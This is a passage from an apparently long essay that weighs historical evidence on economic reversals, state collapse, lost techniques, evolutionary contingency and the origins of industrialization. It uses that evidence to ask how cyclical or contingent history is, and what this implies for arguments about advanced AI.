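| Rarer and milder falls, slower growth | 85 | 2.5% | 15 | 2% | 1.8% | 6.0 times |

The last economy grows more slowly in good years than the original, but after a century its output has risen sixfold, while the original's has risen by about a third. To match that growth with its bad years unchanged, the original economy would have to grow by nearly 6% in every good year.

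Real economies have followed much the same pattern. Broadberry and Wallis compared 142 countries between 1950 and 2011. The richest countries grew in about 84% of years and the poorest in 63%, but the poorest grew slightly faster in the years when they did grow. Across all years, growth averaged 2.83% a year in the richest countries and 0.85% in the poorest. The richest countries' rarer and milder contractions account for 64% of that difference.

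Less shrinking also accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement in growth in 18 European and New World countries, where the average rate rose from 1.40% a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55% in 1950–2008. After 1950, the share of years in which these economies shrank fell from about a third to an eighth, and most of them grew more slowly in the years when they did grow.

In Britain, the pattern goes back to the Industrial Revolution. Between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century, growth in good years fell from 2.85% to 2.47%. Average growth still rose from 0.15% to 0.43%, because the economy typically shrank less in bad years, by 1.98% rather than 2.78%.

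Before the nineteenth century, the economies of Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain all shrank about as often as they grew. Output per person in Italy and Spain fluctuated without any long-run trend, while Britain and the Netherlands kept the gains they made after the Black Death and drifted upwards. The Yangzi Delta, one of China's richest regions, also alternated between growing and shrinking, but it ended at a new low, as Broadberry and Zhai (2025) report in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*. Each region's long-run trend depended on how much of its earlier gains it kept.

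These records may exaggerate how often early economies shrank. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry notes how much guesswork went into an influential older set of estimates for the years before 1870. Newer annual series are better, but they still contain errors. If output actually grew by 1% every year, but historians overestimated it by 2% in every other year, the record would alternate between growth of 3% and falls of 1%. As records improved, both the booms and the slumps would seem to get milder, which is roughly what Broadberry and Wallis found. Their central finding is probably too large to be explained by errors alone, since wars and harvest failures did cause severe falls, but the exact shares are less reliable.

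Broadberry and Wallis find that the move away from farming explains little of this change. With the smaller farming sector of 1841, the British economy of 1270–1348 would have grown by 0.18% a year instead of 0.16%. Faster innovation does not fit either, because it should have improved the good years as well as the bad ones. They also reject population change and government efforts to stabilize the economy as sufficient explanations, and conclude that better institutions made politics more stable.

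If they are right, the fairly smooth growth that Kurzweil treats as a law of technology depends partly on political order. A country could keep inventing and still return to the old pattern if that order broke down. However, a fall in output does not usually mean a loss of knowledge. The closest measure of knowledge in these data is productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour, skill and equipment. In Holland it rose by 0.64% a year between 1540 and 1620, then fell sharply until 1665.

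### Bursts and ceilings

Pre-industrial economies could grow quickly for generations. In 2002 Goldstone named such episodes *efflorescences*, and his examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and eighteenth-century China. Population, trade and living standards rose together, new institutions and ideas spread, and then growth levelled off or reversed. Goldstone thinks the Industrial Revolution did not end this way because Britain combined steam power with a culture of experimental science.

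Output per person has risen far higher in the modern era than in any earlier efflorescence. A believer in cycles can still argue that the modern era is another efflorescence, only longer and much larger. It has lasted about 250 years, roughly as long as one of Turchin's cycles, and people living through earlier efflorescences had no way of knowing that theirs would end.

The historian Ian Morris scores societies on a *social development index*, based on their energy use, the size of their largest city, their ability to wage war and their information technology. The West reached about 43 points under the Roman Empire, then declined and did not return to that level until about 1700. China under the Song dynasty reached almost the same score around 1100 and also stalled. Morris concludes that farming societies had a hard limit, which people exceeded only by exploiting fossil fuels.

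The ceiling reached at the Roman and Song peaks was only about a twentieth of today's score on Morris's index. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris says development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries, but the index has gained about 900 points since the ice age. If current rates continued, it would reach about 5,000 within a century, although Morris does not treat this as a reliable forecast.

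That two civilizations stalled at the same score suggests a ceiling, but the scores rely on rough estimates of ancient energy use and city sizes, and the match could be partly a coincidence. If the ceiling was real, it is evidence for both sides, because it shows that a physical limit can stop growth for more than a thousand years and that people can find a way past it.

The Seshat databank, which Turchin helped to found, covers more societies. In 2018 he and a large team analysed 414 of them from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They scored each on nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. A single scale accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so societies with more of one characteristic usually had more of the others. This suggests that societies in different parts of the world became complex in similar ways. The characteristics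 could also decline together, so the finding does not imply that societies keep becoming more complex.

### Whether states age

If growth causes collapse, older states should be more fragile than young ones. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. In 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's foundation and then levelled off. A second dataset, with 291 societies from the Seshat database, gave a similar result.

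According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives much past 100. The risk for states levels off instead, so a few last far longer than the rest. Chinese dynasties founded in the past two millennia may be an exception, since none lasted much more than 300 years.

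States could last about 200 years on average without following any cycle. If every state had a 0.5% chance of ending each year, whatever its age, the average lifespan would be 200 years, but about 14% of states would end within 30 years and 13% would last more than 400. The evidence that states age is the rise in their risk of ending over the first two centuries, and the average lifespan adds nothing to it.

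The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest come closer to a true cycle. Resilience describes crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population, maize farming and town life declined while violence rose. Each recovery was slower than the one before. Complex-systems researchers often treat slow recovery as a sign that a system is close to a sudden change. But the gaps were about 190, 255 and 140 years, so even here nobody could have predicted the next crisis to within a few decades.

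How historians date a state also affects the result. Kemp helped to build the main dataset and describes its limits in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). In the dataset, a state's end may be a full collapse, Rome's change from a republic to an empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp notes that the data would be far more useful if they separated real collapses from changes of ruler. He left out 30 societies, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilization, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. He also notes that an earlier study of 42 empires found no ageing.

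The apparent ageing could also come from gaps in the historical record. A government that fell after five years may never have been recorded as a state, which would make young states look safer than they were. The levelling-off could be misleading too, because the weakest states fall first and leave sturdier ones behind. The study is still the best evidence that premodern states became more fragile with age, but it measures the survival of governments, which may change hands without people forgetting how to farm or build.

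### Lost techniques

Tasmania is the best-known case in which people may have lost technology. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Early Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but both had disappeared from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded, while their distant relatives on the mainland had boomerangs, fishing nets and spears with separate points.

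In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population, of perhaps 4,000, was too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the last. Most copies are worse than the original, by an average of *a*, but they vary, and a lucky or talented learner occasionally does better. If *b* measures how much the copies vary and *N* is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

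−*a* + *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger group is more likely to contain someone who surpasses the person being copied. The group keeps the skill only if *N*, the number of learners, is at least e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). A skill needs about 600 learners if *a* is seven times *b*, and about 4,500 if *a* is nine times *b*. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore gradually lose the second skill, even without a disaster or sudden forgetting.

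Critics dispute both the case and the theory. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on how risky their environment is, and that simple tools suited Tasmania well enough. Some archaeologists think that giving up fish made sense because other foods provided more energy for less work. Population size predicts the complexity of tools in some comparisons between societies but not in others. The Tasmanians also survived in isolation for about 10,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their culture was failing.

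Even if Henrich is right, eight billion people in constant contact are in little danger of losing common skills this way. His model is more worrying for the small, scattered groups that might survive a global catastrophe. It may also apply to skills that only a few people practise, since it depends on the number of learners, not the total population.

Greece is a clearer example of loss. When its Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BC, the script their clerks used disappeared, and Greeks did not write again for about four centuries. They recovered the skill by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a people across the sea who had kept writing.

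### When there is no outside society

Bostrom's main reply to cyclical theories, illustrated by the Greek case, is that every past collapse was local. Some other advanced society always survived and could continue where the failed one had stopped. People also sometimes rediscover a lost method independently. As Broadberry and Wallis note, the Chinese were smelting iron with coke some 700 years before Abraham Darby rediscovered the technique in England.

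The number of cycles is also in doubt. *Secular Cycles* covers eight, all from England, France, Russia and Rome. With so few cases, a researcher has a lot of freedom to decide where each phase begins, and can make unrelated crises look regular. The survey *The Cyclical Dynamics as Associated with Economic Development* accepts secular cycles but finds hardly any regularity in other pre-industrial booms and slumps. Turchin himself complains that people can cherry-pick history to support opposite conclusions, which is why he wants to test theories against large databases. But in 2021 *Nature* retracted a prominent study of religion based on one such database, Seshat, after critics objected that its analysis had treated missing evidence of a belief as evidence that nobody held it.

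Bostrom's reply is weaker for the present world than for the past. Suppose five civilizations each have a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century. If they are independent, the chance that all five collapse is 1 in 100,000. If any one collapse brings down the rest, the chance is about 41%. Even if they are mostly independent, a 1% chance of a disaster that brings down all five would be a thousand times greater than the chance of five separate collapses.

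Tainter thought that the modern world had already reached this point. He expected the next true collapse to be global, because when a state fails among powerful neighbours, one of them absorbs or supports it instead of letting it fall back into simplicity. Bostrom accepts that globalization may have made civilization as a whole vulnerable. Resilience quotes Kemp and his co-authors, who point to Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as shocks that spread through global connections. Robin Hanson has a related worry that a single world culture could drift into decline without healthy rivals to replace it.

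Connections also help societies recover. Both of those shocks reduced output, but they destroyed very little knowledge, and a vaccine developed in one country soon protected people in others. Libraries and laboratories now exist on every inhabited continent. The lack of a past global collapse is a poor reason to think one cannot happen. But the claim that global collapses would recur forever is much stronger, and a record of local collapses does not support it.

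### Which arguments about AI a cycle would damage

Kurzweil's timetable is the most vulnerable to a cycle that is close to its crisis. If Turchin is right, the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, could face serious disorder in the decades when Kurzweil expects a singularity. But the first American cycle shows that a political crisis does not necessarily stop research. A crisis would have to cut off funding, electricity or the supply of chips for years to upset the timetable.

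Arguments from a research feedback loop are less vulnerable to historical reversals, because they require only a short period without a major interruption. If a state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, it has about a 5% chance of ending within a decade. A risk of that size is little reason to dismiss a forecast that AI will transform research in ten years.

If an argument requires only that a threshold be crossed once, cycles undermine it only if every peak is below the threshold. Under Morris's ceiling, farming societies might have risen to 43 points and fallen back forever without building a computer, if people had never found a way to use fossil fuels and nothing else could have replaced them. To rule out advanced AI, a cyclical theorist has to show that a similar ceiling lies between us and it. Turchin, Tainter and Kemp explain why societies fall, but we can't infer from any of their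 mechanisms how high the next peak can be.

The record of reversals most weakens arguments for a lasting good future. With the same 0.5% risk each year, fewer than 1% of states would last 1,000 years. If a plan depends on one government or company managing advanced AI wisely for millennia, its proponents would need some reason to think that institution would escape the pressures that destroyed nearly all earlier ones.

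A cycle in welfare would also weaken the argument that more capable AI will make most people better off. In Turchin's theory, wages fall when workers become too plentiful. AI systems that can do the same jobs might have a similar effect and could leave many educated people competing for fewer good positions, even as total output rose sharply.

AI might instead break the cycle without making anybody freer. In Kemp's account, extraction eventually weakens a state because rulers depend on the people they exploit, who can stop working, refuse to fight or rebel. Rulers who had machines to farm, fight and keep watch would depend much less on their subjects. Such a state might last far longer than any earlier one, and people living under it would lose the relief that collapse has sometimes brought.

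## Contingency and whether history would repeat its advances

Technology may have advanced for ten thousand years partly by luck. On this view, history has neither a built-in cycle nor a built-in direction. People discovered farming, science and steam power, but if a few events had gone differently, they might still be foragers or peasants. *Contingency* is this dependence on events that could easily have gone otherwise. It matters for long-run arguments because a trend that would appear in almost any history is good evidence of a general tendency, while a lucky one is not.

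### Two meanings of contingency

*Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006) distinguishes two ideas that are both often called contingency. An outcome is unpredictable if the same starting point could have led to a different one. It is causally dependent if a different starting point would have led to a different outcome. A fair coin toss is unpredictable, but it does not depend on earlier tosses. The fall of the last domino in a row is predictable, but it depends on every domino before it. The final position of a marble released inside a bowl is contingent in neither sense, because the marble always ends up at the bottom, wherever it starts.

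Many historical events are contingent in two senses. They required certain earlier events, and those earlier events did not guarantee them. In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem (1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree, where an outcome is more contingent if it is more sensitive to initial conditions. The outbreak of a war might depend on a driver's wrong turn, while a useful crop might spread despite almost any change in the details.

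Sterelny (2016), in *Contingency and History*, asks why some historical paths are more fragile than others. He identifies command-and-control institutions as one source of contingency, and processes that involve a whole population within fairly stable institutions as one source of robustness. If thousands of households decide separately whether to plant a new grain, their whims and mistakes largely cancel out. But when the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, nobody else in China could send out a comparable fleet.

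The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Lewis (2018), in *How fragile was history?*, suggests that wars and empires may be fragile, while a one-sentence history in which people foraged, then farmed, then industrialized seems fairly robust. Christian (2009), in *Contingency, Pattern and the S-curve in Human History*, compares historical details to the coloured dots on an old television screen, which form a picture only from a distance. Broad patterns can survive changes in detail, but an outcome is not necessarily robust because its description is short. For example, "She won the lottery and retired" omits nearly every detail of a person's life but still describes a very unlikely outcome.

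### Replaying the history of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined replaying the history of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils more than 500 million years old. Only a few of those kinds of animal left descendants. Gould suspected that they survived through luck rather than better adaptation, so a replay would probably preserve a different few. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes his conclusion that the chance of anything like human intelligence in the replay would be "vanishingly small".

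Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion from *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem. For example, octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* gives the further example of bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of microbes that each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Conway Morris thinks that evolution keeps finding the same solutions because few work well, and that something like human intelligence was likely to appear eventually.

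Beatty describes a natural test involving Caribbean lizards. No *Anolis* species lives on more than one of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, but the same types recur on all four. Each island has a short-legged lizard that lives on narrow twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues concluded that these types evolved separately on each island, which favours Conway Morris's view.

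But convergence is not guaranteed. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, compare woodpeckers with the aye-aye, a lemur. Both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. The frequency of convergence is also hard to measure, because a list of successes leaves out every lineage that never evolved the solution. As far as anyone knows, intelligence able to build a technological civilization has evolved only once, so examples of eyes and motors provide little evidence about how likely it was.

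### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that comes much closer to a replay. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, with a limited supply of glucose for food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it multiplies a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples that they can later revive. The experiment had passed 65,000 generations by 2018.

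The researchers measure fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with a reference strain and comparing how fast the two grow. A fitness of 1.5 relative to the ancestor means the evolved bacteria grow 50% faster in the same flask.

In all 12 populations, the bacteria became much fitter, grew faster and had larger cells. Mutations often affected the same genes, though rarely at exactly the same place. But only half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and the populations varied considerably in how well they grew on other foods.

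Fitness has kept rising, but ever more slowly. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that the first 50,000 generations fit a *power law*, a curve that slows down but has no ceiling. They compared it with a similar curve that does have one. If *t* is the number of generations, the fitted equations for fitness are

power law: (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095

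curve with a ceiling: 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4,431).

| Generations | Power law | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 1 million | 2.25 | 1.70 |

The power law and the curve with a ceiling are hard to tell apart for the first 20,000 generations, just as an exponential at first resembles an S-curve. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both against more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling.

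This is good evidence against a nearby ceiling, though not against a distant one. Open-ended progress can also be extremely slow. At the experiment's pace, a million generations take about 400 years, and the power law predicts that the bacteria will by then grow only 2.25 times as fast as their ancestor.

The upward trend is also more certain than the ranking of the populations. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every point in time.

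### The population that learned to eat citrate

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers then rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability by generation 65,000.

One success in 12 populations does not prove that earlier history mattered, because a single very rare mutation, equally likely at any time, might also have appeared in only one of them. To test this, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted the population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. If the ability needed only one rare mutation, early samples should have evolved it about as often as late ones. But it reappeared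 only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had probably made it possible.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) later found, in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, that using citrate would have helped the ancestor slightly, but adaptation to glucose then made it harmful. Steady improvement had temporarily closed off the most valuable innovation in the experiment. Further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on a waste product called acetate, made using citrate slightly beneficial again. By then, large improvements in glucose use had become rare, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to get better at it.

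In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that the innovation was contingent. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, it evolved the ability to grow on it within 12 to 100 generations. Even with glucose present, the ability evolved in only a week or two if they moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily. They blame the long delay in Lenski's experiment on its daily transfers and on a broken gene in his strain.

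Their results show that the innovation is easy under favourable conditions, so its rarity in Lenski's flasks doesn't mean it is rare everywhere. But the results don't explain why later samples of his strain evolved it when early ones did not. The outcome is contingent in Beatty's sense of causal dependence if it depends on the starting strain and how often that strain is fed.

The experiment shows that a general trend can be repeatable even when a particular innovation is not. In a survey of 51 laboratory studies, Blount and colleagues similarly found that overall fitness usually repeated better than the genetic changes behind it. In one experiment, researchers moved bacteria from all 12 of Lenski's populations to a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness varied greatly at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. Selection was less able to erase such differences between populations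 that had evolved apart for longer.

Blount and colleagues also caution that natural selection has no clear analogue in human history. We cannot infer from the bacteria how likely an industrial revolution was, but they show why evidence of general improvement is not enough to answer that question.

### Farming many times, industry once

The Americas are the closest thing human history has to a replay. People settled there more than 13,000 years ago and had almost no contact with Eurasia until 1492. People in both hemispheres developed farming, cities, states and writing. But Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and not on carts, and no American society smelted iron. As in Lenski's flasks, the overall direction was similar, but some important innovations appeared in only one hemisphere.

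Farming arose independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. All of these cases followed the end of the last ice age, so they were not entirely separate trials. The anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice-age climate had been too dry and variable for farming. Yet our species lived through an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago and left no sign of farming. A good climate may therefore have been necessary but was not enough.

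Industrialization began independently only once, in Britain. The number of independent origins depends on how fast an invention spreads as well as how likely it is, so this doesn't by itself show that industry was much less likely than farming. Farming advanced across Europe by roughly a kilometre a year, which left people elsewhere thousands of years to invent it for themselves. British machines reached Belgium, France and the United States within decades. Suppose somebody somewhere would independently invent a new method about once every 200 years, but news of the first invention reaches everyone after 50 years. The chance of a second independent invention before then is only about 22%, so we should usually expect a single origin in such a world, even if the invention was bound to come soon.

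### Whether Britain's industrial revolution was likely

Bostrom accepts that a re-run of history might contain no industrial revolution, only slow and steady invention. Historians disagree about how close our own history came to that, largely because they disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution.

Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution happened in eighteenth-century Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines. He calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, would have earned its buyer a return of about 38% in England but only 2.5% in France. British engineers then improved the steam engine until it used less than a tenth as much coal, which made it worth buying where coal was expensive. If Allen is right, industry was likely to start wherever such prices lasted long enough, but not in most other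 places. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that hand-spinners earned much less than he assumed, which weakens his main example.

Kenneth Pomeranz put more weight on geography. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argued that the Yangzi Delta was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century. England escaped the limits of its own land because it had accessible coal and imported raw materials from the Americas. By 1830, replacing American cotton with wool would have required about 23 million acres of extra pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. This account makes the Industrial Revolution look quite accidental, since it depended partly on China's coal lying far from the delta. Later estimates by Broadberry and others suggest that the delta had begun to fall behind by about 1700, so coal and colonies probably don't explain the whole difference.

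Joel Mokyr emphasizes the role of ideas in industrialization. Craftsmen had long known which techniques worked but not why, so they could not easily tell which improvements to try next. In Europe, scientists and craftsmen increasingly shared what they knew, and each discovery suggested others. Europe's political divisions helped, because a thinker persecuted by one ruler could often move to another country. Mokyr does not think this culture of sharing knowledge was inevitable, but it was spread across much of Europe. On his account, a lack of coal in Britain might have delayed industrialization without preventing it.

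Nicholas Crafts questioned in 1977 whether Britain's lead needs a deep explanation. If invention is partly random, England could have come first even if France had the better chance. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: England was twice as likely as France to be first, the two had equal chances, or France was twice as likely. After learning that England was first, we should revise their probabilities to about 44%, 33% and 22%. The result is only weak evidence that England had the better chance, since more than half of the probability still lies with the cases in which it had no advantage. The economist Walt Rostow replied that England's lead was no random walk. He could be right, but he would have to show it from conditions before the Industrial Revolution, because the outcome is a single observation.

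The 2025 Nobel prize in economics recognized work on what keeps growth going once it has started. Mokyr received half of it for identifying the conditions. These include the exchange between science and craft, enough skilled mechanics to turn ideas into products, and a society willing to accept change. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of *creative destruction*. In their 1992 model, firms invest in research to replace the current leader in their market, and the winner earns high profits until another firm replaces it. Each breakthrough comes at a random time, but average growth can be steady. If each breakthrough raises quality by 10% and one arrives every five years on average, growth averages about 1.9% a year.

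The model combines a regular trend with unpredictable innovations, but the trend continues only while newcomers expect to profit and existing firms cannot keep them out. In this account, sustained growth results from institutions that people could dismantle.

### How early choices can last

Even if progress in general is robust, which technologies people end up with may depend on small early events. Economists call this *path dependence*, and W. Brian Arthur modelled it in 1989.

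Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A 5 points more, and the other half value B 5 points more. Each technology also becomes worth 1 point more with every customer who has already chosen it. At first, everyone picks their personal favourite. But once A is six customers ahead, everyone chooses A, including people who would otherwise have preferred B. The market is certain to settle on one technology, which takes 36 customers on average. Each starts with a 50% chance of winning, but if the first two customers happen to like A, its chance rises to 67%.

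Paul David gave the best-known example in 1985, when he argued that the QWERTY keyboard became standard in the early days of the typewriter and survived because typists had already learned it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and US Navy experiments reportedly found that typists who switched soon repaid the cost of retraining.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no benefit from retraining. They also argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can profit by helping people switch, so large and lasting mistakes should be rare.

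This is a strong reply to the claim that people are stuck with a bad keyboard. History may still have mattered, since luck can decide between two layouts that are about equally good. The argument from profit also works best when somebody owns the better alternative and customers can recognize it, which is often untrue of laws and customs. But even a poor keyboard would not undermine Bostrom's claim that the order of discovery does not matter in the end. Path dependence threatens that claim only if an early choice closes every route to some important capability.

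### A success that observers were bound to see

Anyone who asks why technology advanced so far lives in a history where it did. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the way people get evidence guarantees part of what they find. The physicist Arthur Eddington compared such effects to fishing with a coarse net. Someone who catches only large fish with it can't conclude that the sea has no small ones.

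Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that planets like ours have a 90% or a 1% chance of producing an industrial civilization. If she examined one planet at random and found industry there, she should become about 99% confident in the 90% figure. But if only industrial civilizations produce historians, she would find industry in her own past whichever figure was true. On this reasoning, her own past should leave her confidence in each figure at 50%.

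The philosopher John Leslie showed that such reasoning can go too far. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen could never have observed his own death, yet he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Some philosophers therefore think that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Under this principle, called the *self-indication assumption*, the historian would return to 99%. Philosophers still disagree about the principle, which Bostrom rejects because it would also make us nearly certain, without any astronomy, that the universe contains an enormous number of people.

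The selection effect is also weaker for industry than for the origin of life. A planet where life never began has no observers, but a world that never industrialized could still have had scholars who noticed that their tools had changed little since their grandparents' time. If those scholars count as possible observers, living in an industrial world is some evidence that industrialization was likely, but it is not evidence if only people who study industrial growth count.

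The problem mostly does not apply to facts that our existence did not require. Our existence depended on somebody inventing farming, but not on people in New Guinea and the Andes inventing it separately. That farming arose several times is therefore much stronger evidence that it was likely to arise than the single industrial revolution is that industry was likely to arise.

In a related dispute about disasters, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that the past may look misleadingly safe, because no one could find human extinction in their own history. Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias our estimates in the way they claim. As with the prisoner, survival can be evidence that the danger was small. Either way, the effect mainly hides disasters that leave no observers. The historical record of fallen states and shrinking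 economies is much less affected, because survivors can record them.

### What an accidental beginning leaves open

If the great advances were contingent, no law of progress guarantees that civilization will advance regardless of what people do. But progress can still continue from here. A forest fire may start from a very unlikely spark and then spread because the forest is dry. Once it is burning, we can predict how far it will spread from the fuel and the wind, without knowing how unlikely the spark was.

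Even if Britain's industrial revolution was a fluke, today's laboratories, chip factories and research budgets exist. An argument that AI will speed up research within a few decades depends on them and on how hard the remaining problems are, not on whether computers would be invented again if history started over.

Contingency is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's law, which treats the whole record as the product of one dependable process. Contingency also matters if a collapse forces people to start again. If a farming society had a 1% chance of industrializing each century, the average wait would be 10,000 years, long enough for many further disasters. Knowledge that outlasted the collapse could shorten the wait.

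The present causes of growth can also disappear, as when war or bad policy destroys the institutions behind it. If creating those institutions took unusual luck the first time, a later society might not recreate them soon.

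## What natural selection guarantees

Biologists have shown mathematically that natural selection guarantees much less than steady progress. Natural selection is the best-studied process in which better designs tend to displace worse ones, so this result bears on whether competition would guarantee improvement even if luck determined when farming and industry began.

Selection acts on *fitness*, roughly the average number of offspring that individuals of a given type leave. Fitness is not the same as capability, output or welfare. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals with a gut but have lost it, because they can absorb food through their skin. The simpler body is probably fitter for life inside a host.

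### When improvement is certain

Suppose offspring always belong to the same type as their parent, and the fitness of each type never changes. Then

rise in mean fitness per generation = variance in fitness / mean fitness.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it can't be negative, and mean fitness never falls. If two types with fitness 1.0 and 1.2 are equally common, the mean is 1.10 and the variance is 0.01. The mean rises by 0.01/1.10, or about 0.009, to about 1.109. The table continues the example.

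| Generation | Share of the fitter type | Mean fitness | Rise by the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0091 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.109 | 0.0089 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.172 | 0.0041 |
| 25 | 99% | 1.198 | 0.0003 |

This progress is monotonic but not open-ended. Selection uses up the variation that drives it, and mean fitness cannot exceed 1.2, the fitness of the better type. The review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* (2001) explains that selection acts only on genetic variants that already exist.

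Variation also limits the speed of change. According to *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* (2024), selection cannot change the average of any trait faster than the trait's standard deviation multiplied by the standard deviation of fitness. Selection can therefore hardly change a population of nearly identical individuals.

Further improvement needs new types, which come from mutation. But most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so mutation removes the guarantee. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews the biological theory and shows that a population may not settle on the fittest type available. Suppose two traits set a position on a landscape whose height is fitness. One hill is narrow and 2.0 high, and another is broad and 1.5 high. The variance of the mutations is half the squared width of the narrow hill and a hundredth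 of the squared width of the broad one. So many offspring land on the slopes of the narrow hill that long-run mean fitness there is only 1.0. Mean fitness on the broad hill is about 1.36, so the population there wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Frank (2011) recounts in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that nearly everyone took the theorem to mean, at the very least, that a population's mean fitness never falls.

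Natural selection does not always raise a population's mean fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes a 1964 model by Patrick Moran in which fitness depends on two genes and selection lowers mean fitness. This happens because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped a parent may do harm in a new combination.

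Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, rescued the theorem by showing that Fisher had meant something narrower. We can calculate mean fitness by multiplying the frequency of each gene variant by its average effect on fitness and adding up the results. If both frequencies and effects change, then

change in mean fitness = (old effects × change in frequencies) + (new frequencies × change in effects).

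Fisher's theorem covers only the first term, which equals the *additive* genetic variance (the part of the variance that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes), divided by mean fitness if generations are distinct. It is never negative. Fisher attributed the second term to a changing environment, which for him included the climate, crowding, other species and even interactions between genes in the same body. The second term can be negative and outweigh the first.

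Price concluded that mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise, because what counts as fit keeps changing. Fisher knew that a population can't keep growing faster and faster. A population of one million that grew by 1% per generation would reach about 21 billion after 1,000 generations. Over long periods, mean fitness must therefore stay close to the level at which each generation replaces itself.

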